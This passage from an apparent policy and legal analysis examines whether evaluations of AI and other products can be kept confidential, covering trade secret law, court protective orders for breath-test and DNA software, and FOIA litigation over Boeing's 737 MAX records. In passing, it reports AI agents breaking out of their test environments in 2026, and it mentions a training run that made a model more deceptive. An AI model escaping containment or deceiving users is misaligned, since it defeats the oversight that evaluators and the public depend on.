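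The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System protects the people who file reports much more than the information in them. NASA removes identifying details, then publishes many of the reports in a searchable database. The FAA's rules prohibit it from using a report to punish the pilot who filed it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record the violation, but it generally waives the penalty, provided the violation was inadvertent and the pilot reported it within ten days and meets certain other conditions.

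Protected reporting by pilots is probably the best case for the claim that protection produces candour, because a pilot may be the only person who knows about a mistake that caused no damage. It is a poor argument for keeping reports secret, since other pilots can read about the mistake. Nobody can work out how common a hazard is from the number of reports, because an unknown number of pilots stay silent.

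An aircraft manufacturer, by contrast, needs the FAA's approval to sell an airliner for commercial service, so the agency can demand evidence without promising confidentiality in return. The manufacturer may still have trade secrets to protect, but it cannot credibly threaten to withdraw. Confidentiality does not guarantee honesty either. Boeing deceived the FAA about MCAS even though the agency routinely treats manufacturers' technical data as confidential.

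Courts have sometimes applied the candour argument to documents, as in *Critical Mass v. NRC*, a dispute over INPO reports held by the government. But a promise of confidentiality helps most when an evaluator depends on information that people could easily withhold.

### How frontier AI compares

Confidential evaluation is less risky for the public if a regulator can make its own checks, if a small group of firms would all suffer from one firm's failure, and if safety information is available from another public source.

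| | Nuclear plants | Hospitals | Pilots' reports | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator with independent access | Yes, including resident inspectors | Yes, through state inspections | Yes, the FAA can investigate without the report | Limited, and largely absent in the US |
| Small group sharing liability | Yes | No | No | Small group, but no shared liability |
| Separate public record | Yes, including event reports and safety notices | Partial | Yes, including accident investigations | Partial, and mostly written by developers |

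The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request access to general-purpose models and evaluate them. No US agency stations inspectors inside AI companies as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at nuclear plants. Most deep outside access has required the developer's consent. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers usually grant access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts, and can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication.

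An AI developer's threat to refuse access is therefore more believable than a hospital's or an aircraft manufacturer's, and evaluators have reason to worry that demanding publication will drive developers away. The companies in METR's pilot shared information under very protective terms, which is consistent with the candour argument, but nobody knows whether they would have accepted weaker protection. Public pressure can also help evaluators gain access. After AI agents broke out of their test environments in 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, according to Charnock and colleagues.

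Like nuclear utilities, frontier developers are few, and a disaster at one could bring restrictions on all. But they have no equivalent of the Price-Anderson pool, and no insurer with INPO-style access to every company's evaluations. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies, which suggests that insurers are not yet ready to play the role of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. Peer inspection would also be awkward, because few AI companies would want a rival's researchers examining their unreleased models. A utility can lend an engineer to inspect a plant in another region without helping a direct competitor.

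For frontier AI, the strongest part of the candour argument is therefore that developers might refuse evaluation without confidentiality, but most of the safeguards that made confidentiality tolerable in nuclear power are missing. Giving a regulator a legal right of access would weaken the case for secrecy, since developers could no longer refuse. As in aviation, evaluators could also protect the employees who speak to them while publishing the faults those employees describe. Removing a company's name from a report would protect the company much less than removing a pilot's name protects the pilot, because there are so few frontier developers that readers could often guess which one the report was about.

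## Trade secret law and court access to software evaluations

A developer that opens its systems to an evaluator usually asks the evaluator to sign a confidentiality agreement, which binds only the people who sign it. Under trade secret law, a company can also sue a rival that obtains information knowing that someone broke a duty to keep it secret. A contract can call almost anything confidential, but trade secret law protects only information that passes a legal test, and much of what evaluators find may not pass it.

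### What counts as a trade secret

American companies can sue over trade secrets under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 or under state laws, most of which follow a model law called the Uniform Trade Secrets Act. The federal Act covers almost any business, scientific or technical information if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The information must also have independent economic value, actual or potential, because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily work it out by proper means.

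The EU's Directive 2016/943 protects information as a trade secret if it is not generally known or readily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information, has commercial value because it is secret, and has been subject to reasonable steps by the person who lawfully controls it to keep it secret. One of the directive's recitals, which guide interpretation but create no rules of their own, describes commercial value broadly, giving the example of information whose unlawful disclosure would probably harm the holder's financial interests or ability to compete. A company with a damaging test result could rely on this recital, but it would still have to explain how secrecy gives the result commercial value.

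Both laws allow people to discover a trade secret independently. A researcher who buys a device, tests it and finds a fault can generally publish the fault without violating trade secret law, although in Europe a valid contract can restrict such testing. An evaluator who finds the same fault through confidential access may have to keep it confidential.

### Applying the tests to an evaluation

| Information | Is it secret? | Is it valuable because it is secret? | Has the owner taken reasonable steps? | Trade secret claim |
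|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | Usually, apart from open-source parts | Yes, because rivals could copy it | Yes, if the vendor restricts access | Strong |
| Test method | Only if nobody has published it | Yes, if it was costly to devise | Yes, if everyone who received it promised confidentiality | Varies |
| Failure rate | Not if buyers can easily measure it | Sometimes, if the figures are detailed enough to guide a rival's research | As for a test method | Weak for one overall figure, stronger for detailed data |
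| Bare fact that the system failed | Until users notice or someone reports it | Doubtful | As for a test method | Weak |

Source code is the easiest case for trade secret protection. A program can be a trade secret even if it contains many well-known routines, because the way a company combines them can be valuable and unknown.

Who can claim a test method as a trade secret depends partly on who devised it. A developer cannot claim a published industry standard as its secret, but it may be able to claim a procedure that its engineers spent years developing, as Boeing did with its certification methods. If the evaluator devised the method, any secret in it belongs to the evaluator unless its contract with the developer provides otherwise.

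Suppose that a DNA program wrongly links innocent people to a crime scene in one test out of 1,000. A rival could not build a better program from that number alone. A table of errors for every type of sample would help the rival more, because it could reveal which technical problems remain unsolved. Under the narrower definition that courts use in freedom of information cases, how a product performs is not a trade secret. The US Department of Justice's guide to those cases cites a ruling on airbags for this point.

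### Can a failure be a trade secret?

Companies have a good argument that knowledge of failure is sometimes worth money. The official commentary on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act gives the example of long and expensive research proving that a process will not work. An AI company's equivalent might be a costly training run that made a model more deceptive. A competitor that learned of either result could avoid paying for the same work.

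In this example, though, the valuable information is which training method caused the problem. Rivals would learn very little about what to avoid from a finding that the finished model deceived its users in 4% of tests.

A company might reply that rivals could still profit from the 4% figure by showing it to customers. The wording of the Defend Trade Secrets Act offers some support, since it refers to people who can obtain economic value from the "disclosure or use" of information. But this reading would make almost any unpublished defect a trade secret, and more serious defects would be more valuable secrets.

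The best answer to the company's trade secret claim is in a footnote to *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984), a Supreme Court case about pesticide safety data. The Court said that a trade secret is valuable because of the advantage it gives over competitors. If published data reveal a pesticide's harmful side effects and sales fall, the company loses money because customers value the pesticide less, rather than because it lost an edge over competitors, so the government has not taken a trade secret.

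Courts have reasoned similarly about Exemption 4, the part of the US Freedom of Information Act that protects confidential commercial information. Varadarajan's *Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets* describes a 2023 appeals court ruling that the prospect of bad publicity does not make information "commercial".

Neither ruling interprets the Defend Trade Secrets Act, so a judge hearing a suit against an evaluator would not have to follow them. But their reasoning is persuasive, and a company would probably struggle to protect the bare fact of a failure as a trade secret. If the evaluator has promised to keep all findings confidential, however, the company can sue for breach of contract whether or not the findings are trade secrets.

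### Pesticide data and the importance of notice

When a government publishes a company's trade secrets, the company may argue that the government has taken its private property. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution allows the government to take property for public use but requires it to pay "just compensation". A successful claim therefore does not necessarily stop publication, but it can make publication expensive.

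Monsanto had to submit health, safety and environmental data to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to register its pesticides for sale. Congress twice changed the rules on disclosing such data, and the Supreme Court reached different conclusions for data submitted under each set of rules.

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the statute provided | Could disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
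| Before October 22, 1972 | Nothing about disclosure | No |
| From then until September 30, 1978 | The EPA could not disclose data that the company had marked as a trade secret | Yes, under certain conditions |
| After September 30, 1978 | The EPA could disclose all health, safety and environmental data, even if the company called them trade secrets | No |

The Court asked whether disclosure would upset a "reasonable investment-backed expectation". Between 1972 and 1978, Monsanto had a statutory promise of confidentiality that it could rely on. After 1978, it knew that the EPA might publish the data but submitted them anyway to sell pesticides in the United States. The Court accepted this as a fair exchange as long as the conditions were rationally related to a legitimate government interest. It added that a company could keep its data secret by selling only abroad.

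Monsanto also lost on the earliest data, although nobody had warned it that the data might be disclosed. The Court did not read the law's silence as a promise of secrecy, because a company in an industry that had long drawn public concern and regulation should have foreseen that the government might favour disclosure.

A legislature that wants to publish safety evaluations can greatly reduce its legal risk by announcing its plan before companies submit anything. It has much less freedom to publish reports that an agency has already collected under an explicit promise of confidentiality.

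In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for much of the western United States, applied this reasoning to an Oregon law on drug prices. Oregon requires manufacturers to explain large price increases. It publishes what they submit but withholds trade secrets unless the public interest requires disclosure. According to the manufacturers' trade association, PhRMA, companies had claimed more than 10,500 trade secrets by December 2023. Oregon had not published any of them.

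PhRMA argued that every use of the public-interest exception would be a taking. The court disagreed, because the companies knew about the exception when they chose to sell in Oregon. PhRMA's best reply was that the companies had little real choice. In an earlier case about raisins, the Supreme Court had refused to treat permission to sell an ordinary product as a benefit given to growers in exchange for part of their crop. The Ninth Circuit acknowledged that the argument had some support but thought prescription drugs were much closer to pesticides than to raisins.

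The ruling is limited because PhRMA challenged the exception in all its possible uses, which is very hard to do successfully. A company could still claim compensation for a particular disclosure, and the court would then consider the economic harm and the character of the government's action as well as the company's expectations.

In its request for Supreme Court review, PhRMA (2026) contends that the Ninth Circuit has left drug manufacturers unable ever to bring a takings claim over their trade secrets. In June 2026, the Court asked the federal government whether it should hear the case (Moreno, 2026, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*).

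### xAI's challenge to California

California's AB 2013 has brought the same dispute to AI. Since January 1, 2026, the law has required developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must cover topics such as the data's sources and types, whether they include personal information, and how the developer collected and processed them. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, notes that the law has no exception for trade secrets and applies to models released as far back as January 1, 2022. Anthropic and OpenAI have published summaries.

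xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in December 2025. It called its datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company argues that California is taking its trade secrets, that the law unconstitutionally forces it to speak, and that the law is too vague.

In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block enforcement against xAI while the case continued. To succeed on the takings claim, xAI had to show that the information it would have to publish was a trade secret, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's finding that xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry were insufficient.

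The law firm Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that the judge did not uphold the law. He wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing", according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), but an emergency order requires more than a possibility.

xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18, 2026. The judges appeared sceptical of xAI's position and cited their court's recent decisions on drug prices and climate disclosure, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. The court had not published a decision by November 28, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, noted. Judges' questions at a hearing are an imperfect guide to how they will rule.

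Hattingh expects xAI to struggle, because a company could, for example, disclose that it filters its data without revealing a new filtering technique. xAI's objection to the retroactive part of the law is stronger, because a company cannot go back and decide not to release a model in 2022. xAI also says that it had no reason to expect such a law. Hattingh replies that AI regulation was just beginning when xAI made its investments, and that xAI could not reasonably assume that no regulation would follow. Monsanto lost a similar argument over its earliest data, but pesticides, unlike generative AI, already had a long regulatory history.

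The Ninth Circuit's decision will not settle who may read an evaluation report, because AB 2013 concerns a model's training data, not its performance in a safety test. A training dataset could help a rival build a competing product, whereas a finding that the product is dangerous mostly helps the people exposed to it. xAI could therefore win without establishing that safety findings are trade secrets. If California wins, states will have more confidence in requiring high-level summaries, but the ruling would not necessarily extend to a full report with its evidence, and it would not release an evaluator from a confidentiality agreement.

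### Whistleblowers and the public interest

The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects individuals who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. It also protects individuals who include a trade secret in a court filing made under seal, meaning that the court keeps it out of the public record. The Act requires companies to notify employees of these protections and counts contractors and consultants as employees for that purpose, so a person who works for an outside evaluator has a good claim to the protections.

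None of this allows an evaluator to publish a report. The protection covers confidential disclosures to officials and lawyers, not to journalists, and it applies only to suspected violations of the law. An evaluator might find that an AI model can help an amateur break into a hospital's computers, yet no law may have required the developer to prevent this. Since the Act grants immunity under trade secret law, the developer could still argue that the evaluator breached its contract, and it could certainly stop hiring the evaluator.

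European law is broader. The 2016 directive protects people who disclose trade secrets while exercising their freedom of expression, and people who reveal misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity to protect the general public interest. An evaluator could use the second exception if a developer had lied to regulators about a test. It would be harder to use for an honest design mistake, because a dangerous fault is not always evidence of wrongdoing.

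A separate EU directive from 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields from retaliation, including people who work for contractors. In general, whistleblowers may go public only if earlier reports to the authorities brought no appropriate action, if the public faces imminent danger, or if reporting to the authorities would be risky or pointless. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, protects certain employees of developers who raise concerns about catastrophic risks, but it does not protect outside contractors.

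These exceptions are better suited to an employee who discovers a crime than to an evaluator with an ordinary adverse finding. An evaluator that wants to publish such findings needs to secure the right to do so in its contract before the work begins.

### How a protective order works

Courts can sometimes force access that a vendor would never grant voluntarily. The usual occasion is a criminal trial in which the prosecution relies on software, for instance to measure alcohol in a driver's breath or to match DNA. The defendant wants an expert to examine the program, and the vendor objects that its code is secret. Judges often resolve the dispute with a protective order, which grants access but limits what people may do with the information. The terms vary, but a typical case proceeds as follows:

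1. The defence asks for the source code and related records, such as internal tests and lists of known bugs, and explains how they could affect the case.
2. The vendor or the prosecution opposes the request. It identifies the alleged trade secret and describes the harm that disclosure would cause.
3. The judge weighs the defendant's need against that harm. In federal criminal cases, the judge may restrict the evidence that one side shares with the other for "good cause".
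4. The order names the people who may inspect the code, usually the defence lawyers and one or more experts. They promise in writing to obey the order. The vendor can object to an expert who works for a competitor.
5. The experts inspect the code under physical and technical limits. They may have to use a computer with no internet connection and may be allowed to copy only short extracts. These details matter a great deal, because an expert who can read code but not run it may miss faults that appear only in use.
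6. The experts write a report. The lawyers file the complete version under seal and may file a redacted version publicly.
7. At a hearing or trial, the experts can usually state their conclusions in open court. The judge may close the courtroom while they discuss the code itself.
8. When the case ends, the defence returns or destroys the material. The experts must continue to keep it secret and generally cannot use it in another case.

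The last restriction is a serious problem when thousands of people face evidence from the same program. An expert may know about a fault that affects another defendant and be unable to mention it. The next defendant's lawyers then have to make the same request and pay for another review.

### Breath-test software

A software review became public in *State v. Chun*, which the New Jersey Supreme Court decided in 2008. Drivers accused of drunk driving challenged the Alcotest 7110, a breath-testing device made by Dräger. The company eventually made its source code available, and both the defence and Dräger hired software firms to review it.

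The defence's reviewers criticised the code's quality and error handling, but the court found the device generally reliable, subject to conditions. It ordered the state to have a programming error corrected that could produce a wrong result when a driver had to give a third breath sample. It also found that some women over 60 could not breathe out the minimum volume of air the device required, and lowered the minimum for them. The court explained these findings in a published opinion, so other drivers and their lawyers could use them without seeing the code.

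In a later case in Washington State, defence lawyers obtained access to the code of a newer device, the Alcotest 9510, and two experts examined it under a protective order. ZDNet, a technology news site, reported in 2018 that their preliminary report raised doubts about the accuracy of the results. One concern was that the device, as Washington had configured it, did not adjust for the temperature of a driver's breath. After copies of the report circulated among defence lawyers, Dräger accused the experts of violating the order and demanded that they stop, and they abandoned the review. Dräger also disputed their conclusions.

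The Washington findings deserve much less weight than the New Jersey findings because the experts never finished their work and no court tested it. But Dräger's demand prevented anyone from finding out whether the Washington findings were right. A protective order that clearly allowed experts to publish their conclusions but not the code might have avoided the dispute.

### DNA software

New York City's medical examiner developed the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) to interpret samples containing DNA from several people. The program calculated how much more likely the DNA evidence would be if a suspect had contributed to the sample than if an unknown person had. The medical examiner's laboratory used FST in more than 1,300 criminal cases and for years resisted defence requests to inspect the code.

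In *United States v. Johnson* in 2016, federal judge Valerie Caproni ordered the laboratory to give the defence its program's code. The defence's expert, Nathaniel Adams, found that the program sometimes discarded part of the DNA data before calculating its result, a function the laboratory had not disclosed. Adams concluded that the program's correctness "should be seriously questioned", but a protective order kept the code and much of his report from the public.

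The news organisation ProPublica asked the court to lift the order, and Caproni agreed in October 2017. ProPublica then published the code. The laboratory had already switched to a different program for new cases, but people convicted with the help of FST could now learn about the fault.

Publication also let researchers measure how much the hidden function affected results. In *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* (2019), Jeanna Matthews, Marzieh Babaeianjelodar and colleagues ran samples from the laboratory's own validation study. The function affected 104 of 439 samples, or about 24%, and skewed the results towards wrongly including people whose DNA was not in the sample. Adams co-wrote the paper, so it was not a wholly independent check on his report, but other researchers can repeat the analysis because the code is public.

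*State v. Pickett*, a 2021 decision by a New Jersey appeals court, concerned TrueAllele, a commercial program with a similar purpose. Its maker, Cybergenetics, had offered to let a defence expert read the roughly 170,000 lines of code and take handwritten notes, but only if the expert accepted liability of $1 million if the material was mishandled. The company's founder, Mark Perlin, estimated that reading the code line by line would take about eight and a half years.

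The court granted the defence access to TrueAllele's code and related documents under a protective order, so that it could challenge the program's reliability before trial. The court pointed to errors in other DNA programs, including FST. It ruled that the defendant was entitled to a meaningful review, but did not find that TrueAllele was inaccurate.

### Should vendors have a privilege in criminal trials?

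Some courts have allowed vendors to withhold code altogether. In *People v. Chubbs* (2015), a California appeals court held that Cybergenetics could withhold its code under a trade secret privilege because the defendant had not shown that he needed it to test the evidence.

The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler argues against a trade secret privilege in criminal cases in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018). Companies developed the privilege mainly in civil disputes, often against competitors who could exploit what they learned. Criminal defendants are rarely competitors, and a protective order can deal with the remaining risk. Wexler also objects to making defendants prove that the code matters before they have seen it, because someone who suspects a hidden error usually cannot say where it is. She expects vendors to make excessive claims if courts accept the privilege, and thinks it wrong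 to put a company's investment ahead of a person's liberty.

Vendors reply that the best way to test a program is to run it on samples whose contents are known. Perlin has pointed to published validation studies of TrueAllele and has argued that experts do not need the code to judge its accuracy. A code review could find many untidy passages without showing that any of them changed a result, as largely happened in *Chun*. Vendors also fear leaks, because code that took years to write is easy to copy and a court cannot restore a secret's value once it is published. If these risks discouraged companies from developing forensic software, innocent defendants could lose evidence that would clear them.

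The vendors are right that testing and code review reveal different things. Testing can show how often a program is wrong, which reading the code usually cannot. But tests can only reveal errors in situations someone thought to test. FST had passed its laboratory's validation study, and its undisclosed function was discovered only when an outsider read the code. The error in the New Jersey breath-testing device likewise arose only in unusual breath tests. These cases support Wexler's view that defendants should have access to both testing and code review, under a protective order if necessary. They are weaker evidence for publishing all forensic code, although FST shows how much more researchers can learn when a court permits it.

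### Why the public cannot use a defendant's right

A defendant's right to examine evidence exists to make the trial fair, and it applies to software when the prosecution wants to use the program's output against the defendant. Once the defence's expert has had a proper opportunity to inspect the program, the court may consider the right satisfied, even if nobody else reads the expert's report.

The First Amendment does not generally entitle a party in a lawsuit to publish what it learns through the court's disclosure process. In *Seattle Times v. Rhinehart* (1984), a newspaper being sued obtained private information from the other side through that process, and the US Supreme Court upheld an order barring it from publishing the information. The newspaper could still publish the same information if it obtained it from another source.

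The public has a stronger claim to documents that lawyers file with a court, especially if a judge relies on them to reach a decision. American courts presume that people may inspect such records. A company can overcome this presumption by showing a sufficient reason for secrecy, such as a trade secret. A judge may also seal an expert's report for security reasons, as one did with a report on Georgia's voting machines. A newspaper or research group can ask the judge to unseal a document, but only if it knows the document exists.

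Many reports never enter the court record. If a defendant pleads guilty or the parties to a lawsuit settle, an expert's findings may remain in a lawyer's files. Most safety evaluations have no connection to a trial. Someone harmed by an AI system could sue its developer and demand the relevant evaluations, as Capital One's customers did to obtain the forensic report on its data breach. But the developer could ask for a protective order barring the plaintiff from sharing them with anyone else.

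## Freedom of information requests for certification records

People who are not involved in a lawsuit can still ask a government agency for its copy of an evaluation. The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) of 1966 lets anyone request records from a federal agency without giving a reason. The agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. For evaluations of commercial products, the most important is Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and "commercial or financial information obtained from a person and privileged or confidential".

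### How a request proceeds

After the 737 MAX crashes, a passenger group called FlyersRights requested the documents that the FAA relied on in deciding whether the plane could fly again. The FAA's handling of this request, which Tatel describes, shows how the process works:

1. The agency searches for the records. The FAA found more than 100 documents.
2. If the records contain business information that a company may want to keep private, the agency notifies the company. A 1987 executive order requires this.
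3. The company objects to the release of particular passages. The Department of Justice says in its guide to Exemption 4 that supporting evidence should take the form of a sworn statement with specific facts, for instance about who may see the information. In a 2021 case, a judge disregarded companies' objections because nearly all of them were unsworn.
4. The agency decides which objections are valid. FAA staff accepted the vast majority of Boeing's, and Boeing withdrew the others.
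5. The agency redacts the exempt passages and releases whatever it can reasonably separate from them.
6. A dissatisfied requester can appeal within the agency and then sue. The judge considers the question afresh, and the agency must prove that the exemption applies. It usually provides sworn statements and a "Vaughn index", which describes each withheld document and gives the reason for withholding it. The requester has to argue about documents it has never seen.
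7. A company that expects the agency to release its information can sue to prevent this, in what lawyers call a reverse-FOIA case.

Agencies can usually choose to release records even if an exemption applies. They have less freedom with business information because of the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose such information without legal authority. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that decides many FOIA cases, long held that the Act covers everything within Exemption 4. The Department of Justice notes that this may have changed since 2019, when the Supreme Court broadened the exemption. Cautious officials still have good reason to withhold business information, since they could in theory commit a crime by releasing too much, whereas withholding too much exposes the agency to a lawsuit.

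### Reports that no agency holds

FOIA applies only to agency records, so it normally does not cover a report held by a private evaluator. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), a group of doctors wanted the raw data from a study that had linked a diabetes drug to deaths from heart disease. The government had funded the study and had a right to the data but had not obtained them. The Supreme Court ruled that the data were not agency records. Congress later made an exception for some federally funded research.

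The government usually has even less connection to a company's contract with a private laboratory, because it has neither paid for the work nor acquired a right to see it. A FOIA request to METR for the private reports it wrote for AI developers would fail because METR is not an agency. An agency can also read a report without acquiring a copy that the public could request, as the NRC's resident inspectors did with INPO's evaluations.

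Exemption 4 may not protect test results when the government tests a product itself. In 1969 a court held that the Veterans Administration had not "obtained" its hearing aid test results from anyone outside the government, since it had used its own staff and equipment and manufacturers had supplied only the hearing aids. This could matter for requests to government AI institutes, but courts have not been consistent. In 2004 another court treated government inspectors' observations of a company's raisins as information obtained from the company.

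### What counts as confidential

Congress did not define "confidential". In *National Parks & Conservation Association v. Morton* (1974), the D.C. Circuit held that information was confidential if its release would make it harder for the government to obtain necessary information in future, or would substantially harm the competitive position of the company that supplied it. Courts later added a third ground, for disclosures that would make a government programme less effective.

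The D.C. Circuit returned to the question in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992). Critical Mass, an advocacy group, had asked the NRC for INPO reports on the safety and reliability of nuclear plants. According to a law reporter's summary, ELR's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), INPO had compiled the reports from candid comments and evaluations by plant employees. Cowen's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* adds that INPO gave the NRC the reports voluntarily, on condition that the agency not release them without INPO's consent.

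The court kept the *National Parks* test for information that companies must submit. For information they volunteer, it adopted a simpler rule that exempts anything the company would not customarily release to the public. INPO did not have to show that disclosure would cause harm. Its non-profit status did not matter, because the reports could affect the business of its member utilities.

This rule gives agencies and companies a way to avoid disclosure. An agency that could order a company to hand over a report can instead ask the company to submit it voluntarily, and the report then qualifies for the test that makes it easier to withhold. The majority replied that FOIA does not oblige an agency to use its powers in the way that makes the most information public. This is a reasonable reading of the statute, but in adopting it the majority conceded that agencies can avoid disclosure this way.

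In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the requirement of substantial competitive harm. The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper investigating possible fraud in the food stamp programme, wanted to know how much the programme paid individual shops. The lower courts ordered disclosure because it would not cause the shops substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court reversed because it found no such requirement in the ordinary meaning of "confidential", which in 1966 meant "private" or "secret".

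The Court held that information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually treats it as private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether the assurance is essential. According to the Department of Justice, some lower courts have since treated a missing assurance as one factor among several, while others have assumed that the government must have given one, though it can be implied. Courts are more consistent when an agency has told companies in advance that it will publish their information. Several have held that those companies can't claim confidentiality.

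Suppose a car manufacturer gives an agency an outside laboratory's report on its brakes. The manufacturer keeps the report private, the agency promises to do the same, and rivals would learn little of use from it. The changes would matter a great deal to this manufacturer.

| Test | If the law required the report | If the manufacturer volunteered it |
|---|---|---|
| *National Parks* (1974) | Probably public | Public, unless release would discourage necessary submissions |
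| *Critical Mass* (1992) | Probably public | Secret |
| *Argus Leader* (2019) | Secret | Secret |

### What counts as commercial

Information must also be commercial or financial to qualify for the second part of Exemption 4. Courts used to interpret "commercial" broadly, but some have examined the term more closely since *Argus Leader*. The D.C. Circuit did so in its 2023 ruling on bad publicity, which concerned pentobarbital, a drug the government planned to use in executions. The Bureau of Prisons had withheld anything that could identify the drug's suppliers (Pillard, 2023). The court held that the information must itself concern trade or profit, and that the bureau had not shown that the suppliers' names did.

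Reports by outside monitors are a closer parallel to safety evaluations, and courts have reached different conclusions about them. In 2021 a New York court refused to treat information about Volkswagen's compliance programme as commercial, because the government had not shown that it was intertwined with matters such as sales or profits. The same year, a Washington court accepted that a monitor's reports on a bank's controls against money laundering were commercial. The bank had shared information after being assured in the monitor's agreement that the reports would remain private. An account of how a company manages risk could therefore count as commercial or not, depending on what the agency can prove about its connection to the business.

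In 2026, the Sixth Circuit considered documents about industry groups and an insurance policy held by the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company. It found that some were commercial and others were not, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *Energy & Policy Inst. v. Tennessee Valley Auth* (2026).

### The foreseeable-harm requirement

Congress amended FOIA in 2016 out of concern that agencies were overusing the exemptions. Even if an exemption applies, an agency may now withhold information only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits disclosure. The amendment covers requests made after June 30, 2016. The *Argus Leader*'s request was older, so the Supreme Court did not consider how the new requirement affects Exemption 4.

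Lower courts disagree about which interest the exemption protects. In a 2019 case about defence contractors, a federal court in California held that it protects confidentiality itself. Under this reading, an agency can always meet the requirement to show harm, because releasing a confidential document ends its confidentiality. In a case about border wall contracts that same year, a court in Washington, D.C. required the agency to explain how disclosure would harm an interest protected by the exemption, for example by damaging the company's business and so discouraging others from giving the government similar information.

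The Second Circuit's *Seife v. FDA* (2022) was the first appeals court decision on the issue. Charles Seife, a journalism professor, requested documents that Sarepta Therapeutics had submitted to get accelerated approval of a muscular dystrophy drug. Several FDA reviewers had unanimously recommended against approval because of weaknesses in the company's studies, but a senior official overruled them. The FDA gave Seife more than 45,000 pages but redacted parts of the clinical study reports.

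The Second Circuit held that Exemption 4 protects a company's commercial or financial interests in the kind of information it keeps confidential. An agency must therefore show that disclosure would foreseeably harm those interests. Seife still lost because the FDA had described in reasonable detail how releasing the redacted passages would harm Sarepta. His argument that disclosure would benefit public health failed because FOIA has no exception for this.

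The Second Circuit's interpretation is more convincing than the California court's. Congress intended the 2016 requirement to make agencies release some information that technically falls within an exemption, which would never happen if the loss of privacy were always enough to justify withholding it. But "commercial" harm is broader than the substantial competitive harm that the old test required. The manufacturer in the brake example could argue that it would lose sales once customers read about its brakes, even if no rival learned how to make better ones.

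District courts have continued to look for actual harm. According to LAW.co's *Environmental Working Group v. Food Safety and Inspection Service* (2026), one court let the agency withhold Tyson Foods' documents about beef with a climate-friendly label in August 2026, after finding that disclosure would cause reasonably foreseeable competitive harm.

### The 737 MAX documents

FlyersRights sued while the FAA was still reviewing the aircraft. It lost in the district court, then made four arguments on appeal to the D.C. Circuit, which ruled against it in June 2023.

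The group accepted that Boeing customarily kept the information private, but argued that Boeing had lost any reasonable expectation of confidentiality because the FAA had explicitly stated, before Boeing submitted the documents, that they would become public. The FAA did not dispute that such a statement would defeat the exemption, but it denied making one.

FlyersRights relied on four statements by the FAA and two by Boeing. The head of the FAA had told Congress that transparency and "open and honest communication" were among the keys to restoring public trust. Boeing's chief executive had promised "the most open book the world has ever seen". Judge Tatel, writing for the court, held that these general promises were not an explicit commitment to release the disputed documents. He also pointed to an FAA policy that prohibited staff from releasing a manufacturer's proprietary information without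 its written permission. Given this policy, Boeing had little reason to read the promises as a warning that its technical data might be released.

The group's second argument was that Exemption 4, which covers only information obtained from outside the federal government, did not protect the FAA's own comments in four documents. FlyersRights proposed that the exemption should cover agency text that repeats or summarises a company's information, but not text that analyses it. Tatel found no basis for this distinction in the statute. The important question was whether readers could learn Boeing's confidential information from the comments, and the FAA had shown that they could. The FAA had released two of the documents with redactions, which suggested to the court that the agency could tell which comments revealed Boeing's information.

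FlyersRights then argued that the FAA was keeping part of the law secret. Agencies may not regulate people under rules the public cannot read, and the group contended that Boeing's methods for showing compliance had become such rules. The court disagreed. Boeing had developed the methods specifically for the 737 MAX, and no regulation required the FAA to accept them for any other aircraft, so they did not bind anyone else.

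Finally, the group claimed that the FAA could have released more by making narrower redactions. It offered no evidence, understandably, because it could not read the documents. The court accepted the FAA's sworn explanation that further editing would leave only isolated or partial sentences that made no sense without the surrounding text.

*Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets* notes that the opinion does not mention the 2016 foreseeable-harm requirement, although FlyersRights made its request after the requirement took effect. The omission may not have changed the result, because Boeing claimed that disclosure would help competitors and the FAA agreed. But if the requirement had been applied carefully, the FAA would have had to connect that harm to particular passages.

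Six aviation safety experts filed a brief supporting FlyersRights. They and other outsiders could read the FAA's published summary of its review, which explained that Boeing had changed the software and hardware, revised its manuals and proposed new pilot training. But they could not check the withheld data and methods that Boeing had used to show that the changes satisfied the FAA's rules, such as the assumptions behind a safety calculation. They also could not read all of the FAA's comments to find out whether its staff had raised objections that Boeing failed to answer.

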